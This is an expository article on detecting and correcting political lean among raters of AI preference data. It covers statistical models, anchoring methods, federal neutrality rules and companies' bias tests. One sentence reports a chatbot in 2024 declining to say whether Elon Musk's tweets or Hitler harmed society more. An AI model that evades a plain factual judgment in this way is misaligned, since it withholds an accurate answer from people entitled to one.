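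A study should report the size of the interaction as well as its p-value, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a huge dataset. An interaction term of 0.49 in log-odds is an odds ratio of about 1.6, which in this example means 12 more choices in every hundred.

The last step is to correct for the number of tests. An analyst who repeats this for 20 political topics at the usual 5% threshold should expect one false alarm even if politics has no effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here, but it is strict and can miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. An analyst can also test whether all the terms together improve the fit before looking at any one of them.

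A significant interaction term shows that the groups differ, but not which of them departs from a neutral judgment. A gap of 0.49 is equally compatible with bias among left-leaning raters, right-leaning raters, or both. The cause might not be political. If the left-leaning raters were younger and the left-leaning answers happened to be more informal, a difference in taste between age groups would produce the same result. Adding an age-by-informality term would help check for this, as would giving the same raters non-political pairs that differ in informality.

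### Where the slant scores come from

All of this requires a value of z for each answer. One way to get it is to have answers written with an assigned slant, as Fulay and colleagues did with their paired political statements. Each pair can then cover the same topic at a similar length. If one side's answers are better written, this mainly biases estimates of the whole pool's lean. Estimates of the difference between groups are less affected, since both groups see the same difference in quality.

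An answer written to have a particular slant may not have it. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) had ten people read 500 articles that seven language models had written from assigned ideological positions, and the readers recognised the intended position in 75% of cases. At worst, a similar failure rate would mean that a quarter of answer pairs had their slants reversed. A rater who really chooses the left-leaning answer 73% of the time would then appear to choose it 62% of the time, and the estimated log-odds would fall from 1 to 0.47. Pairs written to differ in slant may also be more partisan than a chatbot's usual answers, so they show how raters respond to strong slant, not how much slant affects an existing dataset.

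For real answers, analysts usually have human or AI coders score the slant. These coders are independent of the raters under test, because raters who agree with an answer may see it as neutral, which would hide the effect the analysts are looking for.

Coders are noisy, however. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people scored 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and their average scores had a correlation of 0.626 with those of three AI judges. The researchers deliberately made this comparison in the condition where the AI judges agreed least. If the human averages were correct and the AI scores were those averages plus random error, using the AI scores would shrink an estimated γ to about 39% of its true size (0.626 squared). The actual shrinkage is probably smaller, because the human averages also contain errors.

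How well coders agree also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three AI judges classified answers as for, against or neutral on an issue. Pairs of judges chose the same category 70–78% of the time for answers from open-weight models (those anyone can download), but 40–58% for answers from closed ones.

Coders' own politics can also distort z. A coder who places every answer one point too far left does no harm, because the formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. But a coder who regards mildly left-leaning answers as neutral will record no difference between them and truly neutral ones, so those pairs will add nothing to the estimate of γ. Comparing the gaps between scores given by left-leaning and right-leaning coders would reveal this.

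There may also be little slant to measure. When Aldahoul and colleagues had judges classify a GPT model's answers on political topics, a majority called 80.8% of them neutral, 12.8% liberal and 6.5% conservative. If a developer drew pairs at random from answers like these, both answers would fall in the same category in about two-thirds of the pairs, and those pairs could provide little evidence of rater ideology.

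One can also estimate slant from the choices themselves. Political scientists use ideal-point models to place legislators on a line from their votes alone. They estimate a position for each legislator and a direction for each bill, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The term γ(zA − zB) has the same form, with raters in place of legislators and pairs of answers in place of bills, so one can estimate γ and z together.

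X's Community Notes, a system in which users rate the helpfulness of notes added to posts, produces a score of this kind for each rater. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the score closely follows political ideology, with left-leaning raters at the negative end. The study used the score to test whether raters' politics changed how they rated AI-written notes compared with human-written ones. Its statistical model includes interactions between author type and both the rater's score and the square of that score. The squared term allows raters at both extremes to react differently from those in the middle. These interactions measure differential rater functioning by political ideology, although the notes are grouped by authorship rather than slant, and users rated them one at a time.

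An ideal-point model finds whatever divides the raters most, which may not be politics. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. Their model split the raters into groups of six and four, each with its own scale of racism. The two scales correlated at 0.60, and the comments on which the groups disagreed contained more political language. However, the raters had similar social backgrounds, and Cucco and colleagues don't identify the split with party or ideology. The groups may just have disagreed about where strong opinion becomes racism.

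The signs are also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every γ and every z leaves the predictions unchanged. Something outside the labels must therefore fix which end is left. Raters' own descriptions of their politics could do this, and would also show whether the dimension is political at all. Fitting z to the raters' disagreements will produce some pattern even from noise, so the analyst should estimate z from some raters' labels and test it on others'. Finally, estimating an answer's slant this way requires labels from many raters, but most preference datasets have only a few labels for each pair.

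### Hate speech and the groups it targets

The most thorough use of these tests on AI training data concerns hate speech ratings. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) examines whether raters judge comments differently when the comments attack their own group. Starting from the many-facet Rasch model, it looks for differential rater functioning in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in three ways.

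One method was to fit the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, holding the difficulty of the questions fixed so that the two scales matched. This gave each of 4,276 raters two severity estimates, and the difference between them was the rater's lean. The median Black rater leaned 0.35 towards rating comments about Black people as more hateful, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful rating by 1.42. The median white rater had almost no lean, with a multiplier of 0.97. Leans varied widely within both groups, so race would be a poor guide to any one person's ratings.

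The raters' politics also predicted their leans. Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people relative to comments about white people. The evidence for this difference by ideology (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) was far stronger than for the difference by race (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴), but p-values also depend on how many raters are in each group, and Sachdeva and colleagues report the largest effects for race. When they repeated the analysis on comments about liberals and comments about conservatives, the raters' leans again differed by ideology (p < 0.001). This shows directly that raters' politics can interact with political content, at least when raters judge one comment at a time.

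Another method kept a single severity for each rater and added a term for each combination of rater and target group. The resulting leans correlated at 0.77 with those from the first method, but most of the individual terms were not significant, as expected when each person rated only a couple of dozen comments. Restricting the analysis to raters with p-values below 0.10 gave the same overall pattern. This doesn't fully correct for multiple tests, because around 430 of the 4,276 raters could pass that threshold by chance even if none had any lean.

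The third method pooled raters by race and estimated a term for each combination of eight rater groups and eight target groups, using 55,603 ratings. As a set, the 64 terms improved the fit (p = 7.6 × 10⁻⁸). White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to see hate in comments about their own group, at the 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction for all 64 terms would lower the threshold to 0.0008. Only the results for white raters (p = 0.0001) and Black raters (p = 0.0007) would remain significant, since the p-values for Asian and Middle Eastern raters were both about 0.02.

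The study has a weakness similar to the problem of measuring slant, because the raters themselves recorded which group each comment targeted. They agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for race). If Black raters more readily noticed that a hostile comment was about Black people, then the raters' own race partly determined which comments counted as being about Black people. Having separate coders label the targets would have avoided this.

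The nine language models in *Rating the Raters* also changed their severity with the group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by adding a term for each pairing of a model with one of 14 target groups. They found 82 of these terms significant at a lenient 10% threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. A joint test of all the terms strongly rejected the hypothesis that the target made no difference.

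All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted. They generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models gave lower hate ratings than predicted and the less capable ones gave higher ratings. Since the scale came from human raters, these differences measure departures from the human pool. If the human raters had underrated the hostility of comments about Muslims, an accurate model would look oversensitive.

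Sachdeva and Boudol used the same approach to test whether the order of the questions, which should be irrelevant, affected ratings. Reversing the order made four of the nine models significantly less likely to rate content as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a more hateful rating fell by a factor of 1.84, a larger effect than Black raters' own-group lean in the earlier study. An AI rater's apparent political lean could also come from the layout of the prompt, so tests for one should vary which answer appears first.

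None of the 14 target groups was political. The corpus includes comments about liberals and conservatives, though, so an auditor could use the same model to check whether an AI rater more readily labels attacks on one group as hateful than attacks on the other. Comparing raters by ideology is harder when the raters are language models, because they have no party membership to record. An auditor could give them political personas, but that would test how well they imitate partisans.

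### The missing test on preference pairs

No one seems to have published a test of whether raters' political ideology interacts with the slant of the answers in pairwise preference data. Several studies have some of the elements such a test would need.

The closest is by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots at once about a topic of their choice, and then said which was better or declared a tie. The researchers analysed the results with a Bradley–Terry model that also allows ties. Each of the 28 chatbots has an overall skill, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The advantage of chatbot i over chatbot j for a given rater is

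η = (θi − θj) + (ui − uj)/√3

where u is the sum of the chatbot's adjustments for that rater's three groups. These adjustments are a form of differential rater functioning, and since they belong to particular chatbots, they don't cancel. Estimating all three together also helps to separate politics from age, so that a preference common among young people doesn't pass for a preference of the left.

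Chatbot rankings differed modestly with raters' politics. A chatbot's rank within a political group differed from its overall rank by 1.5 places on average, compared with 2.8 for age groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so small shifts in rank may partly be noise.

These results provide little evidence about γ, because the content type is the chatbot and not the slant of its answers. Republicans might prefer a chatbot for its politics, its tone or its brevity, and the adjustment would look the same. Politics probably mattered little in most conversations anyway, as the most common subjects were health, sport and technology. Petrova and colleagues could estimate γ more directly by selecting the political conversations, having independent coders score both chatbots' replies for slant, and adding an interaction between the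 rater's politics and the slant. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalyses the same votes, but its main comparison is between raters of different ethnicities.

Other studies record the raters' politics and a measure of slant, but not which answers the raters prefer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and judged which was more slanted. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Judgments like these would make a good source of z, particularly where the parties agree.

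*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) uses 39,820 real choices between policy proposals, made by 1,991 Chilean adults. Of the participants, 653 placed themselves on the left and 503 on the right. But choosing between policies doesn't involve a separate judgment of quality, as choosing between answers that differ in accuracy or clarity does, so a left-wing voter who picks a left-wing policy isn't accepting a worse answer for political reasons.

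A proper test looks feasible. Suppose left- and right-leaning raters judge the same pairs, with a slant gap of 2, and their average γ differs by 0.1, less than half the difference in the earlier example. If each rater gives 20 labels, and the correlation between one rater's choices is again 0.1, an analyst would need about 4,500 labels from each side, or about 230 raters a side, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Community Alignment dataset records the political stances of its 3,603 raters, so it may contain enough people. But its answers would still need slant scores, and raters from both sides would need to have judged enough of the same political pairs.

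## A lean the whole rater pool shares

Tests for an interaction measure how far apart left-leaning and right-leaning raters are, but do not identify the neutral point. If every rater in the pool slightly favours left-leaning answers, the labels look the same as they would if left-leaning answers were better. No statistical method can separate these two explanations using only the pool's labels.

### Two readings of the same labels

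The proof takes a few lines. In the interaction model, the log-odds that a rater with ideology weight γ chooses A over B are

(θA − θB) + γ(zA − zB)

Pick any number c. Add c × z to the quality of every answer, and subtract c from every rater's γ. The log-odds become

(θA + czA − θB − czB) + (γ − c)(zA − zB)

The change in quality adds c(zA − zB), and the change in γ subtracts the same amount. Every rater's choice probabilities stay the same, so the two versions fit any set of labels equally well, however large. Better slant scores don't help, because the two changes cancel for any values of z. Asking for marks instead of choices doesn't help either, because a mark depends on θ + γz − ρ, which the same substitution leaves unchanged.

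Suppose three raters compare a left-leaning answer (z = 1) with a neutral one (z = 0):

| Rater | γ if the answers are equally good | γ if the left-leaning answer is 0.8 better | Chooses the left-leaning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 80% |

In the first reading, all three raters lean left. In the second, where c = 0.8, one is neutral and the other two lean in opposite directions. With c = 2, all three would lean right but mostly choose the left-leaning answer because it is so much better.

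An analyst has to choose a value of c to get any estimates. The usual way is to set the average γ to zero, as with severity. This gives the second reading and defines the pool's average as neutral. Correcting for ideology then means scoring each answer as rater 2 would, which puts the left-leaning answer 0.8 ahead. A plain Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would put it 0.76 ahead. If the first reading is correct, the correction has made the lean slightly worse. Starting from an even split, a policy tuned on the corrected scores at β = 0.5 would give the left-leaning answer 83% of the time. Shrinkage doesn't solve this, because it pulls each rater's γ towards the same average.

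The analyst could instead assume that slant and quality are unrelated across the answers, which would give the first reading. But if left-leaning answers in the dataset are more accurate, the analyst would count the raters' preference for accuracy as bias. Neither assumption can be tested with the labels.

Raters 1 and 3 differ by 1.2 in every reading of the labels, and the quality gap between two answers with the same slant is also the same in every reading. A developer can therefore use labels alone to bring raters of different politics to a common point. Locating that point requires an anchor, which is an item or rater whose position comes from a source outside the pool's labels.

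### Checkable facts and mirrored pairs

Questions with checkable answers are one possible anchor. Fact-checkers could prepare pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with the correct answer leaning left in half of the pairs and right in the other half. Suppose the pool picks the correct answer 80% of the time when it leans left and 60% of the time when it leans right, which gives log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41. If the errors are equally easy to spot in both halves, correctness contributes the average of the two, about 0.90, and slant adds or subtracts 0.49. If the two answers in each pair differ in slant by 2, the pool's average γ is about 0.25.

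The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Raters with no lean could produce the same figures if the left-leaning falsehoods were harder to spot than the right-leaning ones. Raters who are careful about facts may also let their politics decide when there is nothing to check, so a γ estimated from factual pairs could be too low for questions of value, such as whether the rich should pay more tax. People also disagree about which facts are settled.

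The two answers in a mirrored pair differ only in political side. One might praise a Democratic senator for voting against the party line, and the other a Republican senator in the same words. The answers should be equal in quality by construction, so any consistent preference for one side directly measures the pool's average γ. With a slant gap of 2, 400 independent labels would estimate this average with a standard error of about 0.05.

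Exact mirrors are easy to write for party names but hard for policies, because the left and the right rely on different arguments and evidence. A rater may also be loyal to a party without favouring its tax policy. If the left-leaning versions are better by 0.3 on the quality scale, the estimate of γ will be 0.15 too high, and more labels won't reduce that error.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people from different countries use the same scale differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican ones, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. The researchers also asked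 everyone to rate fictional people with varying political influence, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone rated the same fictional people, differences in those ratings show how each respondent uses the scale. When the researchers compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that measures political institutions around the world, mostly has experts rate countries they know well, so experts on different countries rate few of the same cases. V-Dem also has experts rate vignettes about hypothetical countries, and some rate additional real ones. These extra ratings help its statistical model put all the ratings on a common scale.

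A developer could have writers prepare two test answers, or vignettes, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, that deserve the same mark. If the pool gives the first 5.2 out of 7 and the second 4.6, the pool leans left by 0.6 marks on that pair. The method assumes that raters judge vignettes by the same standard as real answers and that they all understand a vignette in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful in politics, because an answer with two arguments for a carbon tax and two against may seem balanced to one rater and falsely balanced to another who thinks the evidence favors one side. The measurement also depends on the writers' judgment that the two vignettes deserve the same mark.

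Real political parties can serve as common reference points too. *Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (2022) describes a method in which survey respondents place parties on a scale and a statistical model accounts for differences in how they use it. Asking raters to place well-known politicians would show what each rater means by "left" and "right". That would improve their slant scores, but it wouldn't fix the zero of γ, since the proof holds even when every slant score is perfect.

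### Approval across viewpoints

X's Community Notes looks for approval from people who usually disagree. This approach is known as bridging. Users rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The core model is

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for raters who like most notes. The product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for the rater term and the product, and the system ranks notes by it. In X's published design, a note generally needs a note term of about 0.40 to count as helpful.

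Here is an invented pool with an overall mean of 0.2, rater terms of zero, 80% left-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) and 20% right-leaning raters (viewpoint −1):

| Note | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Pool average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

Q has the higher average because most of the pool is on its side. Ranking by the note term puts P first.

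The proof also applies here, because the formula has the same structure as θ + γz − ρ and the same substitution works. The pool's average viewpoint is 0.6. If we subtract 0.6 from every rater's viewpoint and add 0.6 times each note's viewpoint to its note term, the predicted ratings stay the same. But Q's term rises to 0.54 while P's stays at 0.5, so Q now ranks first. When the pool's average viewpoint is defined as neutral, bridging gives the same result as a plain average.

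Community Notes chooses among these versions by penalising large values, and in the published design the penalty is five times heavier for note terms than for viewpoints. The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain approval where it can. This is a sensible choice for finding notes with broad support, but the result depends on who rates the notes. If everyone in the pool were left of centre, the viewpoint scale might run from centre-left to far left, and a note could win approval "across viewpoints" without any conservative having rated it.

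Even in a balanced pool, approval from both sides is an unreliable test of truth or neutrality. Both sides can believe the same myth, and a politician's supporters may reject an accurate note about that politician's false claim. On the tax question, an answer that recommends a small rise might please moderates in both parties, but it still takes a position, and people who want no rise or a large one could reasonably call it slanted.

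Researchers have used approval across a group to train language models. Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a reward model to predict how much each member of a group would agree with a statement, then combined these predictions to choose among statements that a language model had written. Participants preferred the chosen statements to those from a model that had only been prompted to find consensus. But when the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the chosen statement. A reward model trained this way can find agreement only among the people whose opinions it is given. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using ratings from Community Notes to train models that write notes, which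 would make approval from people with different viewpoints part of the reward.

### An outside panel

A developer could also have a panel from outside the pool judge some of the same pairs. If the pool's average γ is 0.3 higher than the panel's, the pool leans left by 0.3 relative to the panel. This method treats the panel's average as neutral, so the result depends heavily on the quotas and weights used to form the panel.

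The best-known outside measure of political slant in language models is the 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which is the basis for Polarization Research Lab's Model Slant dashboard. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall starts from the premise that contested political questions have no ground truth, so one can only compare answers with each other. The researchers therefore asked a representative sample of Americans to judge the models' answers and averaged their judgments.

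Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, about four times Google's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. Hall reports that Grok ranked as the most left-leaning in a later run on models released by late summer 2025. Companies have since replaced these models, so the method is now more useful than the rankings.

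The lean is hard to dismiss as a Republican complaint because the parties agree on it, but its size depends on who is in the sample. Suppose Republicans place an answer 0.4 to the left of neutral and Democrats place it 0.1 to the right. On average, a panel split evenly between them would rate it 0.15 to the left, and a panel with four Democrats for every Republican would rate it neutral.

The participants judged quality as well as slant. Republicans gave Republican-slanted answers higher quality ratings than Democrats and Independents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. This is the same interaction between rater and content, but in quality ratings instead of choices between two answers. All three groups gave their highest ratings to answers without a perceived slant. That result may be partly circular, because someone who dislikes an answer may call it both slanted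 and poor.

Raters who prefer neutral answers can still share a lean if they put the centre in the wrong place. Suppose an answer at position z loses (z − m)² from its score, where m is the point the raters regard as neutral. The change in score is then −z² + 2mz − m². The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in a comparison, and the middle term acts like a shared γ of 2m. If the raters' centre is 0.4 to the left of the true one, the effect is the same as a shared leftward γ of 0.8.

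Perceived slant is also a poor guide where the facts are clear. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that neutral answers may favour the status quo. Hall cites Google's Gemini, which in 2024 declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. A developer who judged answers only by perceived neutrality would risk rewarding answers like that one.

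A survey of finished answers can't trace a lean to the raters either, since the lean could equally come from pretraining or guidelines. It is mainly useful as a final check. If a developer corrects the labels and the public still sees the tuned policy as left-leaning, the corrected labels may have kept a shared lean, or the lean has another source. The researchers also found that when a model was instructed to be neutral, people perceived less slant in its answers and rated their quality higher. Such an instruction is much cheaper than collecting new labels.

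### Neutrality in federal rules

US federal policy requires neutrality from the language models that agencies buy, but it doesn't define which position counts as neutral. President Trump issued the requirement in an executive order in July 2025. In the White House budget office memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry it out. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

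The last requirement may not cover a lean that raters share without anyone noticing, because such a lean is hardly intentional. The order, which Harper (2026) quotes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of a dogma. That marks one position as off-centre without indicating where the centre is.

Vought's memo doesn't set a passing score. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and the memo mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as one possible method. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. In practice, each vendor can decide what counts as neutral.

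The rules were still changing in late 2026. On 20 October, a Pentagon memo confirmed that compliance is mandatory and supplied template contract language, which, Harper reports, the military's branches can adapt to each purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had moved away from the language of neutrality. Its March draft of an AI contract clause called for "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and its June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The final version, in force since 19 October, drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an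 AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and the clause still lets it request documents about the unbiased AI principles. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Developers again lack an agreed neutral point. If a model mentions climate change unprompted in an answer about farming, an official could count this as accuracy or ideology, and the contract wouldn't settle which.

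In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a different standard, based on what consumers reasonably expect. Under the proposal, a company that secretly distorts its model's output for ideological reasons may be deceiving customers who expect objectivity and accuracy. The draft wording quoted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) would let a company avoid the charge by being open about its aims. Techdirt opposes the proposal and complains that the FTC has no evidence of what consumers expect. A survey like Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's could supply some, but it would probably show that Democrats and Republicans expect different things.

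### The zero in companies' own tests

Since federal agencies can accept vendors' own evaluations, the companies' definitions matter more than they otherwise would. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, and used them to develop the scoring instructions. An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each model's answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

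- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The Model Spec therefore defines what counts as neutral, though even the reference answers don't score zero. The scale measures the amount of bias, not its direction, so left-leaning and right-leaning faults add up instead of cancelling. OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal prompts made models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. The models may respond asymmetrically to the two sides, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative, which is the usual problem with mirrored pairs of prompts.

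Anthropic defines zero political bias as equal treatment. Its test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and checks whether the responses differ in ways such as depth or willingness to help. The company has acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 97% of the pairs even-handedly, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

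Grok did well on this test, yet Americans in the Model Slant study saw it as one of the most left-leaning models. Both results can be right. A model might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but argue for abolition when asked what the United States should do. Only the second kind of question would reveal the left lean. The studies may also have used different versions of Grok.

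Both companies rely on AI graders, which have their own baseline for what counts as neutral. When Anthropic repeated its test with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude, the two sometimes disagreed about the same pair of responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests this happened because Claude gave more weight to whether both responses had comparable substance and presentation. Hall objects more broadly to companies using their own models as judges and reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

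In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that language models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a grader has the same bias when it scores chatbot answers, a developer who tunes a policy until the grader calls it neutral would push the policy to the right of the centre implied by the articles' labels. Testing the grader on answers that an outside panel has already rated for political lean would measure this shift relative to the panel's judgments.

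## Modelling each rater separately

Once a developer has an anchor for the neutral point, they next need to estimate how far each rater is from that point. An ordinary reward model can't do this, because it gives an answer the same score regardless of who is judging. A per-rater model gives each answer x a separate score for each rater j, written r_j(x), and predicts a rater's choice between two answers from the difference between that rater's scores for them. Training works as before, except that each label adjusts the scores for the rater who gave it.

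### Four designs

An ordinary reward model uses a language model to turn the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h(x). An output head then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest per-rater design gives each rater their own head and shares the rest of the model. If some combination of the numbers in h(x) tracks slant, a left-leaning rater's head can put a positive weight on it, which amounts to an ideology weight γ. But a head has thousands of weights, and 20 labels from a rater are too few to estimate them reliably. A rater who joins later also has no head.

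Another design gives each rater a short learned vector, e_j, and feeds it into one shared network along with h(x). Raters who make similar choices end up with similar vectors, so one rater's labels help to predict another's. This design can represent γ only if the network lets the vector change how the text affects the score. If the network just adds the two contributions, r_j(x) = f(x) + g(e_j), then g(e_j) is a form of severity and cancels in every comparison.

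A more economical approach trains a few reward functions on everyone's labels and gives each rater their own mixture of them:

r_j(x) = w_j1 × r_1(x) + w_j2 × r_2(x) + …

With two functions, one might reward accuracy and the other left-leaning framing, and a rater's weight on the second would then be γ. Training doesn't guarantee this split, because if r_1 and r_2 fit the labels, then r_1 + r_2 and r_1 − r_2 fit them equally well with different weights. The developer would have to compare the functions with independent slant scores to find which combination measures slant.

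It is probably better to build the slant scores in from the start:

r_j(x) = θ(x) + γ_j × z(x)

This is the interaction model from educational testing, with a neural network estimating quality. Training requires a slant score for each answer, but the developer can then score new answers with θ(x) alone. The anchor is still necessary because without it θ(x) can absorb any lean that all the raters share.

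The last design takes one common reward and rescales it for each rater, with a slope α and an offset β.

| Design | Score for rater j | Numbers to learn per rater | Can it express an ideology weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output head | w_j · h(x) | Thousands | Yes, if h(x) contains slant |
| Learned vector | f(h(x), e_j) | Tens or hundreds | Yes, if the vector changes the effect of the text |
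| Mixture of reward functions | w_j1 r_1(x) + w_j2 r_2(x) + … | A handful | Yes, if some mixture tracks slant |
| Rescaling | α_j r(x) + β_j | Two | No |

### Shrinkage

Most raters give too few political labels for a reliable estimate of γ. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × pool average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

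τ² is the variance of the true γ between raters. V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate, or how much it would vary if the same rater labelled fresh sets of pairs. The expected squared error of the shrunk estimate is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ², and this choice of ω minimises it.

If τ² = 0.25, a rater with V = 1 keeps 20% of their own estimate, and a rater with V = 0.1 keeps 71%. For evenly matched pairs with a slant gap of 1, V is roughly 4 divided by the number of labels, so the first rater gave about 4 labels and the second about 40.

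| Labels | V | Weight on own estimate | Squared error, own estimate alone | Squared error, pool average alone | Squared error, shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| About 40 | 0.1 | 71% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

With four labels, a rater's own estimate is much worse than assuming that the rater is average. It is worse still when the answers differ little in slant, as real chatbot answers often do. With a slant gap of 0.2, even 40 labels leave V at about 2.5, and the rater's own estimate gets only 9% of the weight.

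The analyst must also estimate τ². Raters' separate estimates vary partly because the raters differ and partly because of noise, so the analyst subtracts the average V from the variance of the estimates. If that variance is 0.75 and the average V is 0.5, τ² is 0.25. If the result is negative, the usual practice is to set τ² to zero and give every rater the average estimate.

### PEBS and the limits of rescaling

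Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, combined shrinkage with the rescaling design and tested it on PRISM's slider marks, which run from 1 to 100. The method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the reward model's scores into that rater's marks.
3. Shrink each rater's slope and offset towards the average.

By Raj's variance estimates, a rater with 6 marks keeps about 56% of their own offset, and one with 144 marks keeps about 97%.

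Raj then predicted marks that the method hadn't used, for 1,394 raters:

| Method | Typical error, in points on the slider |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage cut the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line to all raters. The reduction fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, which is a fairer test because marks within one conversation tend to be alike. Predictions also got worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that if people from under-represented groups gave fewer marks, the method pulls their estimates most strongly towards the majority.

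The method did not improve predictions of which answer a rater would prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the individual lines, and Raj proves that it cannot change when the slopes are positive. Suppose the common reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. A rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 40 would give them 50 and 45, and a rater with a slope of 12 and an offset of 20 would give them 44 and 32. Both raters still score A higher. For the same reason, best-of-N sampling with one rater's line would return the same answer as sampling with the common model.

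This makes rescaling a poor remedy for ideology. In the earlier example of a divided pool, the common reward model scored the left-framed answer higher, although the right-leaning raters chose it only 30% of the time. Multiplying the model's scores by a positive slope cannot bring the predicted rate below 50%. A negative slope could, but it would also imply that those raters prefer inaccurate answers to accurate ones. Most of PEBS's gain has even less to do with ideology, because it came from shrinking the offsets, which, like severity, cancel when two answers are compared. That step alone cut the error by 7.46%.

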